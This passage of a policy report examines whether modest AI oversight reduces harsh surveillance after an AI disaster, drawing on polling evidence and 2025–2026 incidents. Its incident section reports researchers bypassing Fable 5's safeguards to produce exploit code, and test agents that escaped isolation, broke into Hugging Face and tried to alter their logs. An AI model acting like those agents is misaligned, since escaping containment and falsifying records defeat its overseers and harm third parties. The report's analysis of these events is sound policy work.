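The survey does support a weaker version of the advocates' assumption. Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, found that people who felt more threatened were less supportive of civil liberties, but that the effect depended on how much they trusted the government. People who distrusted it were reluctant to give up their rights even when they were very worried about another attack. In one analysis, people who felt no threat and never trusted the government chose the civil-liberties position about 70 per cent of the time, compared with a little under 50 per cent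 for people who were very worried and always trusted it.

Trust in government had risen sharply after the attacks, so President Bush had more public goodwill than most presidents would have after an AI disaster. The finding also complicates the softening effect. If modest oversight persuades people that the government understands AI, they may trust it more in a crisis and let it monitor them more closely. Oversight would then have to calm their fears enough to outweigh the effect of this added trust.

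Davis and Silver interviewed some of the same people again in 2003 and 2004. Fear of another attack had hardly declined, and by 2003 the share who favoured liberty on the general question had fallen from 55 to 50 per cent. Between 2003 and 2004, changes in a person's trust in government predicted changes in their views better than changes in fear did. But fewer than half of the original participants took part in 2003, and fewer still in 2004, so the later results are less reliable.

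### How quickly willingness faded

Longer series of polls show a clearer decline. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked whether it will be "necessary for the average person to give up some civil liberties" to curb terrorism. Gallup asks whether to take any steps needed to prevent terrorism, even if they violate civil liberties, or to stop short of violating them. The table gives the share who chose the security answer. The Pew figures come from *Ten Years after 9/11* (Pew Research Center, 2011) and *Eight Years After 9/11, Fewer See Need to Sacrifice Liberties for Safety* (Heimlich, 2009), and the Gallup figures come from *Americans Still Say Liberties Should Trump Anti-Terrorism*.

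| Date | Pew question | Gallup question |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2001 | 55% | – |
| January 2002 | – | 47% |
| Later in 2002 | 49% | 33% |
| 2006 | 43% | – |
| 2009 | 27% | – |
| 2011 | 40% | – |
| June 2015 | – | 30% |

On Gallup's question, support for putting security first fell 14 points between January and September 2002 and then changed little. Pew's figure halved over eight years and then partly recovered. The results may differ partly because Pew asks for a prediction. Someone who hates the idea of losing their privacy can still think the loss will be necessary.

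Wording matters at least as much as timing, and polls can support either the claim that the public will trade liberty for safety or the claim that it won't. In August 2011, 40 per cent told Pew that the average person would have to give up some liberties. A month earlier, 64 per cent had approved of sacrificing some rights and freedoms to fight terrorism, according to AP-NORC's *The public is divided on whether sacrificing some rights is needed* (2023). The AP-NORC question was whether the sacrifice is *sometimes* necessary, which is easier to agree with.

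A similar decline followed the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995. That month, 53 per cent of Americans with an opinion told one pollster that the average person would have to give up some liberties. When another pollster asked the same question in March 1996, the figure was 32 per cent.

Willingness to trade liberty for safety can also return after a new attack. In 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks, 47 per cent of Americans worried more that anti-terrorism policies went too far in restricting civil liberties, and 35 per cent that they did not go far enough to protect the country. By December 2015, soon after the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, California, 28 per cent worried more about liberties and 56 per cent more about protection, according to the Benton Institute's *Americans feel the tensions between privacy and security concerns*. In an AP-NORC poll of 1,042 adults that month,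 majorities of both Republicans and Democrats favoured warrantless monitoring of Americans' internet activity for signs of terrorism. In March 2023, less than a third of the 1,081 adults AP-NORC polled supported warrantless monitoring of any kind of communication it asked about.

So a majority may accept harsh measures for only months. This is limited comfort to the advocates, because the PATRIOT Act became law about six weeks after the September 11 attacks. A law passed while people are frightened can stay in force after they change their minds.

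### Fear of disease

Comparing frightened people with calm ones can't show that fear changes people's views, because the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, someone who has always respected authority may both believe official warnings and accept surveillance. To isolate the effect of fear, researchers have to change how frightened people are.

*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) studied willingness to trade liberty for safety during the COVID-19 pandemic, using about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries. Most came from a weekly survey that ran from March 2020 to January 2021 in 13 countries, including the United States, India, Japan and Sweden. A second, more detailed survey covered 13,352 people in seven countries, including China and South Korea, in March and April 2020.

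In the main question, people rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that they were willing to sacrifice their own rights and freedoms during such a crisis to maintain the health and well-being of the whole society. A rating of 6 or more counted as willing. At the start of the pandemic, 77 per cent were willing on average. The share was 83 per cent in China, about 61 per cent in the United States and 42 per cent in Japan.

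In the detailed survey, a random half of participants outside China read about how exponential spread of the virus overwhelms hospitals and how measures such as social distancing slow it down. The other half did not read this information. Reading it made people more worried about health, which let the researchers estimate how much the extra worry changed their views.

A rise in worry of one standard deviation increased the share of people willing to sacrifice their rights by 16 percentage points. The difference between people who saw the information and those who didn't was probably smaller, because a few screens of text and pictures are unlikely to raise worry by a full standard deviation.

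The researchers checked this against real events by comparing people's answers as COVID-19 deaths in their region rose and fell. When higher local deaths raised worry by one standard deviation, willingness to sacrifice rights rose by 10.5 points and willingness to let the government use personal data rose by 12.9 points. Because the two methods agree, they provide good evidence that fear makes people more willing to give up liberty, at least during an epidemic.

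Willingness to sacrifice rights varied a good deal within countries. People in the poorest quarter of the income distribution were 14 points less willing than people in the richest quarter, and Black Americans were 8 points less willing than White Americans. People whose preferred party was in power were 4 points more willing, which fits Davis and Silver's finding about trust. South Koreans who had fled the North during the Korean War, or whose close relatives had, were much less willing than other South Koreans, which suggests that people who have known an oppressive government fear it more.

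Willingness fell between March and mid-June 2020, as infections declined and people worried less. Throughout the ten months, people who were more worried were also more willing, by about 11 points for each standard deviation of worry. This suggests that tolerance for restrictions rises and falls with fear. The survey ended in January 2021, well before the pandemic did, so it can't show whether some of the tolerance remained once the fear had gone.

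### What people say and what they accept

The 77 per cent figure probably overstates how ready people were to accept surveillance. The question described their sacrifice as protecting society and didn't specify which rights they would lose. Alsan and colleagues also asked how many of every 100 people who would otherwise die of COVID-19 a particular measure would have to save before respondents supported it. Among people who had not read the health information, the average answer was 49 for tracking the phones of infected people and 55 for tracking everyone's, which are very demanding standards. Reading the information lowered these averages by about 11 and 14 lives, respectively.

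The same gap appears in the terrorism polls. In 2002, when almost half of Americans told Pew that people would have to give up some liberties, only 33 per cent favoured government monitoring of personal calls and emails. Support for such monitoring stayed low, at 34 per cent in 2006 and 29 per cent in 2011, while willingness to give up liberties in principle rose and fell.

People's behaviour may also differ from their answers. In the COVID-19 experiment, greater worry made people 22 points more likely to want a link to a contact-tracing app, but wanting a link doesn't show that they would keep the app for months. In France, more than 60 per cent of respondents said in the spring of 2020 that they would sacrifice their rights in such a crisis. Yet when the government launched its StopCovid app that June, it had only about 1.9 million downloads in three weeks, in a country of 67 million. Infections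 had fallen by then and the app had technical faults, so distrust was only one possible reason. In the COVID-19 research, people's survey answers did match their choices in a later test, such as whether to give $1,000 of research money to a privacy organisation.

Americans who opposed monitoring in a survey did not necessarily oppose the law that expanded it. When Davis and Silver's interviewers asked about the PATRIOT Act in 2003, 62 per cent of respondents thought it would make them safer and 40 per cent thought it would reduce their civil liberties, so some must have held both views. A government can win support for a package of measures even if most people would reject some of them.

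Many opinions are also easy to change. When Davis and Silver's interviewers asked people who favoured indefinite detention to suppose that innocent people could be locked up for a very long time without charge, 42 per cent moved towards the civil-liberties position. When people who opposed detention heard that it might prevent other crimes, 43 per cent moved towards security. Public support for surveillance after an AI disaster might therefore depend heavily on whether people heard more about the threat of another attack or about people the police had wrongly accused.

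Fear may also raise support only for measures that people expect to work, a pattern found in research on American attitudes to counterterrorism. Scanning conversations with commercial chatbots would not catch an attacker who used an altered open-weight model on a private machine, so such an attack might not raise support for scanning if the public knew this.

### Opinion about AI

Experiments about AI have so far measured how worried people are. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read randomly assigned news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described harms it already causes, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophic risk without reducing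 concern about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms throughout.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of human extinction distracts people from problems such as biased algorithms. They found that even a headline can make people more afraid of AI, which makes the first step of the advocates' reasoning plausible. They did not measure support for surveillance, so for the next step, from fear of AI to support for monitoring individuals, advocates have to rely on the evidence from terrorism and COVID-19.

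Polls about AI show wide support for regulation, but their questions are mostly about companies. In a Pew survey of 5,410 American adults, published in April 2025, 58 per cent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 per cent that it would go too far. In a Gallup poll of more than 3,000 adults that spring, 80 per cent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. The Gallup question combines AI safety with data security, and someone who wants stronger data security may be asking for protection from surveillance.

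No published study appears to have tested whether an AI disaster would increase support for surveillance of individuals. No published poll appears to have asked about monitoring chatbot conversations in the same words before and after the AI incidents of summer 2026. Without such a comparison, high support in a later poll would not show that the incidents caused it.

### An experiment that would test the argument

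Researchers could test how public opinion contributes to the softening effect fairly cheaply. They would randomly assign people to four groups and give each group a short news report. Two groups would read about an attack in which someone used an AI model to shut down hospitals and kill several hundred people. The other two would read an ordinary report about the AI industry. In each pair, one group would learn that for the past three years the law had required AI developers to publish safety plans and undergo outside audits, and the other would learn that no such law existed.

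All participants would then say whether they supported particular measures, such as scanning all chatbot conversations, registering owners of powerful chips, or licensing AI developers. The researchers would have to analyse measures against companies separately from surveillance of private people, because an oversight law might reduce support for one but not the other.

Suppose the support for scanning chatbot conversations came out as follows. The numbers are invented.

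| | No oversight law | Oversight law in place |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary report | 20% | 20% |
| Report of a disaster | 50% | 42% |

The disaster raises support by 30 points without the law and by 22 points with it, so oversight softens the public's reaction by 8 points. If support instead rose to 60 per cent with the law, the softening effect would be negative. That could happen if people concluded that mild rules had failed and only harsh ones would work.

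Reliably detecting an 8-point difference would take about 1,000 people in each group, or 4,000 in total. A 4-point difference would take about four times as many, more than Hoes and Gilardi had in their three experiments combined. A small study that found no effect would therefore be weak evidence that there is none.

The design could also vary whether the attacker used a company's own service or an altered open-weight model, since audits might reassure people only in the first case. Researchers could ask the same people again a month later to see whether the effect lasted. They could also offer participants a real choice, such as whether to sign a petition against the scanning, and compare it with their stated views.

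Reading about an imaginary attack is less frightening than living through a real one. The COVID-19 research offers some reassurance, because reading about the danger had a broadly similar effect to rising local deaths. But its participants were already living through a pandemic when they read the information, while participants in the AI experiment would not be living through an AI disaster.

### Governments that act before anyone asks

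Even a perfect experiment would measure what people want, which may have little to do with a government's first decisions. President Hollande declared France's state of emergency within hours, and Israel's government approved phone tracking overnight. Leaders may still be guessing what the public will accept when they act this quickly, and researchers disagree about how much public opinion matters. Some think public fear drove most of the measures after 2001, while others think presidents and prime ministers drove them and public opinion mainly limited how far they could go.

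Public opinion has more influence when a government needs a new law, wants to renew an old one, or depends on people to install an app. It could not restrain the NSA's collection of telephone records while the programme was secret. Gallup suggests that greater concern for civil liberties may help explain why Congress cut back some surveillance powers in 2015, but by its own figures most of that change in opinion had happened by September 2002.

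Majority support would not resolve the concern about liberty either. If 61 per cent of Americans would willingly give up some rights in a crisis, the other 39 per cent would have to live under the same measures. Poorer and Black Americans would be overrepresented in that group, and they have more reason than most to worry about how the police would use new powers.

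## What governments did after AI incidents in 2025 and 2026

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody knows how a government would respond to one. But the responses to several serious incidents in 2025 and 2026 ranged from a congressional hearing to the sudden withdrawal of a widely used model. These responses are a first, partial test of the argument that modest oversight now prevents harsher surveillance after a catastrophe.

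### Chip buyers and chatbot users

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and that the model had carried out most of the operation. A House committee held a hearing the next month, but Congress passed no law in response.

Alexander defended chip rules by citing customer checks on chip sales. Those checks date from January 2026, but no incident prompted them. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department's January rule set the conditions for those sales, including checks on who would use the chips remotely. The checks were therefore part of a relaxation of export controls, and they applied to exporters and their business customers.

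*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. On 16 November, during a scandal over whether restricted chips had reached China, the department issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent such chips in overseas data centres. Controls now covered renting chips as well as selling them, again because of competition with China.

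The incident with the clearest consequences for private people happened in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, Canada, where an eighteen-year-old killed eight people on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over messages about gun violence. Its staff had discussed telling the police, but the company decided the messages did not show the credible and imminent threat its policy required for a referral. When this became public, Canadian ministers summoned the company's representatives to Ottawa and warned that they might legislate. OpenAI agreed to refer more cases to the police.

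The ministers used no legal power, and the company has not gone back on its promise. The burden falls on users, because a lower threshold means the police will hear about more people who were never going to hurt anyone. This is surveillance as this report defines it, and it took only days of public anger to bring about. Many readers will still think it reasonable, since a therapist may also have to report a patient who threatens someone. Canada had no general AI law at the time, but one that only required safety plans for catastrophic risks probably would not have helped. A law that set the threshold for reporting users might have done more to protect them.

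### Voluntary review by the intelligence agencies

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Officials were worried about how well new models could find and exploit software flaws. According to Leicht, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had become involved because small banks feared cyberattacks.

Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies test models' hacking abilities with a classified benchmark. The NSA director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorize compulsory licensing or clearance before release.

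The order placed no restrictions on AI users, but it gave a central role to the agency that had secretly collected Americans' telephone records. Much of the process is also secret. The administration finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed them that month. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still had not published the framework some weeks later.

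Leicht thinks that the agencies' power will come from seeing models first. An official who dislikes a model can delay its release without banning it, by running the tests slowly or returning a call a few days late. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that the review may miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short. Both could be right, since an informal system can give officials a lot of power over companies that are afraid to refuse review but little over those that do refuse.

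### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Only ten days later, the administration went well beyond voluntary review. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, available only to selected partners for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

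At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone.

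The two sides gave very different accounts, both described in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI adviser, said the administration issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused its request to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and it called the flaw narrow and the vulnerabilities minor.

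Anthropic later tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable removed very little danger. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but it named the models it tested, so outsiders with access to the Amazon report could check the result.

The legal basis was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export, without first proposing a public rule. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter covered nearly all foreign nationals, although the regulation it cited concerns military intelligence in a few countries, including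 Russia and China.

The same essay questions whether answering a prompt counts as an export, since someone who uses Fable never receives the model's weights or code. The government could reply that a rival can copy some of Fable's abilities by training its own model on Fable's answers. But the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the country already exempts the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein finds the legal case plausible on its face, but notes that the House passed a bill in January to cover remote access, presumably because its members thought existing law did not.

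The letter was an emergency power under this report's definition. It formally applied to one company, though it also singled out people by nationality and cut off users who had done nothing wrong. It did not order surveillance, but if the government repeated it, developers would have a strong reason to check every customer's passport so they could keep serving Americans.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. To block the reported technique, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and accepted that it would refuse more harmless coding work. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt notice of serious misuse, advance copies of its threat reports and computing power for official tests. Some of this extended existing cooperation, but Anthropic was in a weak position to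 refuse after losing its best product for 18 days.

The episode also shows how safety measures can reduce users' privacy without a government order. Anthropic already required customer data from Fable to be kept for 30 days so it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. If audits and safety plans push companies to catch misuse, they will probably watch their users more closely, which would make *m* in the inequality higher than the text of the law suggests.

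OpenAI got milder treatment. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Leicht describes this as pressure not backed by any law.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most alarming incident came in July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Each agent was supposed to work separately from the others. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

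This was far closer to the loss of control that safety advocates fear than the flaw in Fable was. Yet the government did not use its export powers against OpenAI as it had against Anthropic, and two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident. The cases differed in that the agents were running inside OpenAI, so there was no public product to withdraw, and the administration already had a quarrel with Anthropic. Rozenshtein notes that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order against Fable, and that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities. The harshness of a response may depend less on the size of the incident than on who caused it, which would make H₀ and H₁ hard to estimate from the danger alone.

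On 29 September 2026 the president and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the president's preferred term for AI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). These measures resemble the duties in modest oversight, but nobody can enforce them.

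Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and benefits, and that it will review how companies report breaches and hacks. In November the Justice Department set up its own task force to stop foreign actors and fraudsters from misusing American AI, according to Novak's somewhat derisive *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This*. Neither announcement gave officials new legal powers over companies or the public.

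### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

Congress had passed no law on frontier models by December 2026. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, report incidents and undergo independent audits. Representative Jay Obernolte proposed it on 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), so its drafters had probably written most of it before the break-in at Hugging Face became public. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

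Most of the FRONTIER Act is modest oversight, but one provision goes further. The commerce secretary could issue an "emergency order" to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A critic can say that the bill already combines modest oversight with a harsher power. An advocate can answer that the commerce secretary stopped Fable without any such law, and that the bill would at least require him to find a catastrophic risk first.

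In October Anthropic circulated its own draft bill with tighter limits. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge. Earlier disasters suggest that such a provision would be useful because it restrains the state as well as the company. However, it would only restrain action against models, not government attempts to read users' conversations.

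Other proposals go much further. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, and Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans criminal penalties for company employees who deploy unauthorised systems. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, Representative Lori Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act with stronger reporting and audit duties. According to Lau and colleagues, she may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author.

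These proposals target companies and the people who work for them. Democrats have also promised to investigate how federal agencies use AI for surveillance, so the incidents have led some legislators to want less monitoring of the public.

### The United States and the European Union

The table shows the main North American responses and where they stood at the beginning of December 2026.

| Response | Trigger | Legal basis | Who bears the burden | Reversed? |
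|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks on chip sales, January | Decision to allow sales to China | Export regulations | Exporters and their customers | No; a rule on rented chips followed |
| Pressure on OpenAI in Canada, February | Mass shooting | None | Chatbot users | No |
| Executive Order 14409, June | Models' hacking ability | Presidential authority over agencies | Developers that take part | No |
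| Controls on Fable 5, June | Reported way round its safeguards | Export regulations | Anthropic, its users and foreign staff | Yes, after 18 days, but with new commitments |
| White House accord, September | Concern after a summer of incidents | None | Companies that signed | No |
| Super Intelligence Force, October | The same concern | Presidential authority over agencies | Nobody directly | No |

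The European Union already had a law on general-purpose models. The European Commission could enforce it from 2 August 2026 and sent companies information requests that month. A company that receives one has to answer questions, but its customers can keep using its models.

An advocate could fairly say that the softening effect predicts this. American officials had no law designed for the problem, so they stretched an export rule to cover it and cut off everyone's access to a model. European officials used a milder tool that was available to them.

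The comparison is much weaker than it looks. The Commission could not have used its new powers when the United States withdrew Fable in June, so the two governments were not responding to the same event with the powers they had at the time. The leading developers are American, so Washington can stop a model at its source and probably feels more responsible for what the model does. The European Union has no quarrel with Anthropic like the Pentagon's, and it has stricter privacy laws and a different division of power between its central institutions and member states. Any of these differences could explain a gentler response.

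The United States also had milder tools. Its regulators can demand information from companies under ordinary consumer-protection law, and California's SB 53 already applied to the main developers. The lack of a federal AI statute therefore did not force the government to use the export letter.

Two cases are also too few to show whether AI laws affected the responses. Suppose the laws made no difference and each government was equally likely to respond mildly or harshly. There would still be a one in four chance that the government with the AI law responded mildly and the one without it responded harshly. Researchers would need many incidents and several governments with and without AI laws, preferably similar in other ways.

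Even if the difference is real, it would concern small incidents, and an information request made in a quiet August is little evidence of how a government would respond to a catastrophe. The AI Act leaves national security to the member states, so if someone used a model to kill thousands of people in Paris, France could still declare a state of emergency and search homes without a warrant.

### Controls that grew without a catastrophe

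Critics can read the same events as growth in government oversight. In less than a year, and without a catastrophe, the US government introduced checks on chip customers, extended its controls to rented chips, gave the NSA a role in reviewing models, pulled one model from the market and put an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy.

Officials needed little force, which is the best evidence for this reading. Leicht says that the government stopped Anthropic when it wanted to give more partners access to Mythos, and that no sensible developer will now simply release a frontier model. He expects that infrastructure providers will eventually ask permission before they host models, and that multinationals will do the same before they move model weights abroad. If he is right, the United States may get something close to licensing, even though its executive order disclaims it.

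The advocates' demands have grown too. In 2024 Anthropic asked for narrow rules on transparency. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to have the power to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous. Days after he published this proposal, the government blocked Anthropic's model. The company objected to how the government had used its power but still wanted a statute granting the power to block models. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that demands would increase as AI improved. But Anthropic would say that its models had become far better at hacking in the meantime, and asking for more because the facts have changed is not necessarily a slippery slope.

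The Trump administration also loosened controls. In 2025 it rescinded Joe Biden's main executive order on AI and a rule that had placed model weights under export control. It later agreed to sell better chips to China, and it gave Fable back. The Congressional Research Service observes that some tasks in the 2026 order resemble those in the order Trump had revoked. The administration thus rebuilt part of a system seventeen months after dismantling it, so controls have not simply ratcheted upward.

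These events are also a problem for the critics, because there was no federal oversight law to cause the growth. This suggests that a good deal of growth would happen with or without oversight. A statute might slow it by giving companies grounds to refuse informal demands, or speed it up by giving officials a firmer legal basis. The events of 2026 can't show which, because no federal statute passed.

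Governments mostly expanded their control over companies. Surveillance of private people increased mainly through the companies' own choices and government pressure like Canada's, which no frontier AI law on either side of the Atlantic was written to address.

### Whether disclosure, audits and incident reports prevent disasters

Because the case for a softening effect is so uncertain, the answer depends heavily on the prevention effect. There is hardly any direct evidence of that effect for AI. SB 53 had been in force for six months when agents belonging to OpenAI, a San Francisco company, attacked Hugging Face. One failure doesn't show that the law is useless, but it may have been poorly targeted. Chan and colleagues argue that existing reporting rules either don't properly cover how companies use AI in their own research or don't specify what companies should measure.

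Other industries offer better evidence. Since 2010, US mine owners that report to the financial regulator have had to include their safety records in their financial reports, although those records were already public elsewhere. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared these owners' mines with others and found that injuries fell by 13 per cent and citations for safety violations by 11 per cent. Disclosure alone seems to have made the mines safer, probably because investors and managers paid attention to numbers they had previously ignored.

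Laws on reporting incidents have had smaller effects. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) found that American state laws that make companies tell people when someone has stolen their data reduced identity theft from such breaches by about 6 per cent on average.

The best evidence on audits comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to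 report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

An AI audit law could therefore have a large effect or almost none, depending on its details. Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. But the Indian factories' auditors had a subtler incentive to please their clients, the prospect of being hired again. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, but letting developers choose their auditors would be a known risk.

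All three studies concern harms that happen often enough to count. Catastrophes are too rare to study that way. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2 per cent a year and oversight cuts it by a quarter, to 1.5 per cent. Over a century, we would expect two catastrophes without oversight and one and a half with it, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. A rule can also reduce common accidents without reducing rare ones, if the two have different causes.

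Researchers can instead study whether oversight leads companies to find and fix dangerous faults. In the Fable case, an outside report led Anthropic to build a classifier, which government testers examined. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. But if much weaker models could do the same work, the fix prevented very little harm. Anthropic and several other companies are now drafting a common scale that would score such flaws by how much they add to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack they allow, and how easy they are to find and use. If developers had to report flaws on such a scale, outsiders could at least see whether the serious ones were becoming rarer.

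### Planning for an AI emergency

Governments have done more to collect warnings than to decide how to respond to them. In California, developers' incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires. Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to create a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its next budget.

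More than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. They want it to respond quickly to incidents, using members' contacts to find the cause and advising colleagues. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a crisis line to China, modelled on the Cold War line to Moscow, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

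Chan and colleagues argue that governments have to prepare such measures in advance and activate them as evidence appears, because AI may advance faster than ordinary policymaking. The paper, which Winter co-wrote, repeats Winter and Bullock's argument for early capacity, and its proposal carries the same risk of abuse.

This planning is almost all about stopping models, which would help little after an attack with an open-weight model. The proposals for kill switches and emergency orders leave important civil liberties questions unsettled, including whether officials could then search chatbot records, how long they could keep what they found, and who could make them stop. The Super Intelligence Force could take up these questions in its report, due around the start of February 2027. But its job under its charter is to propose ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities,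 the same ones that officials stretched to withdraw Fable.
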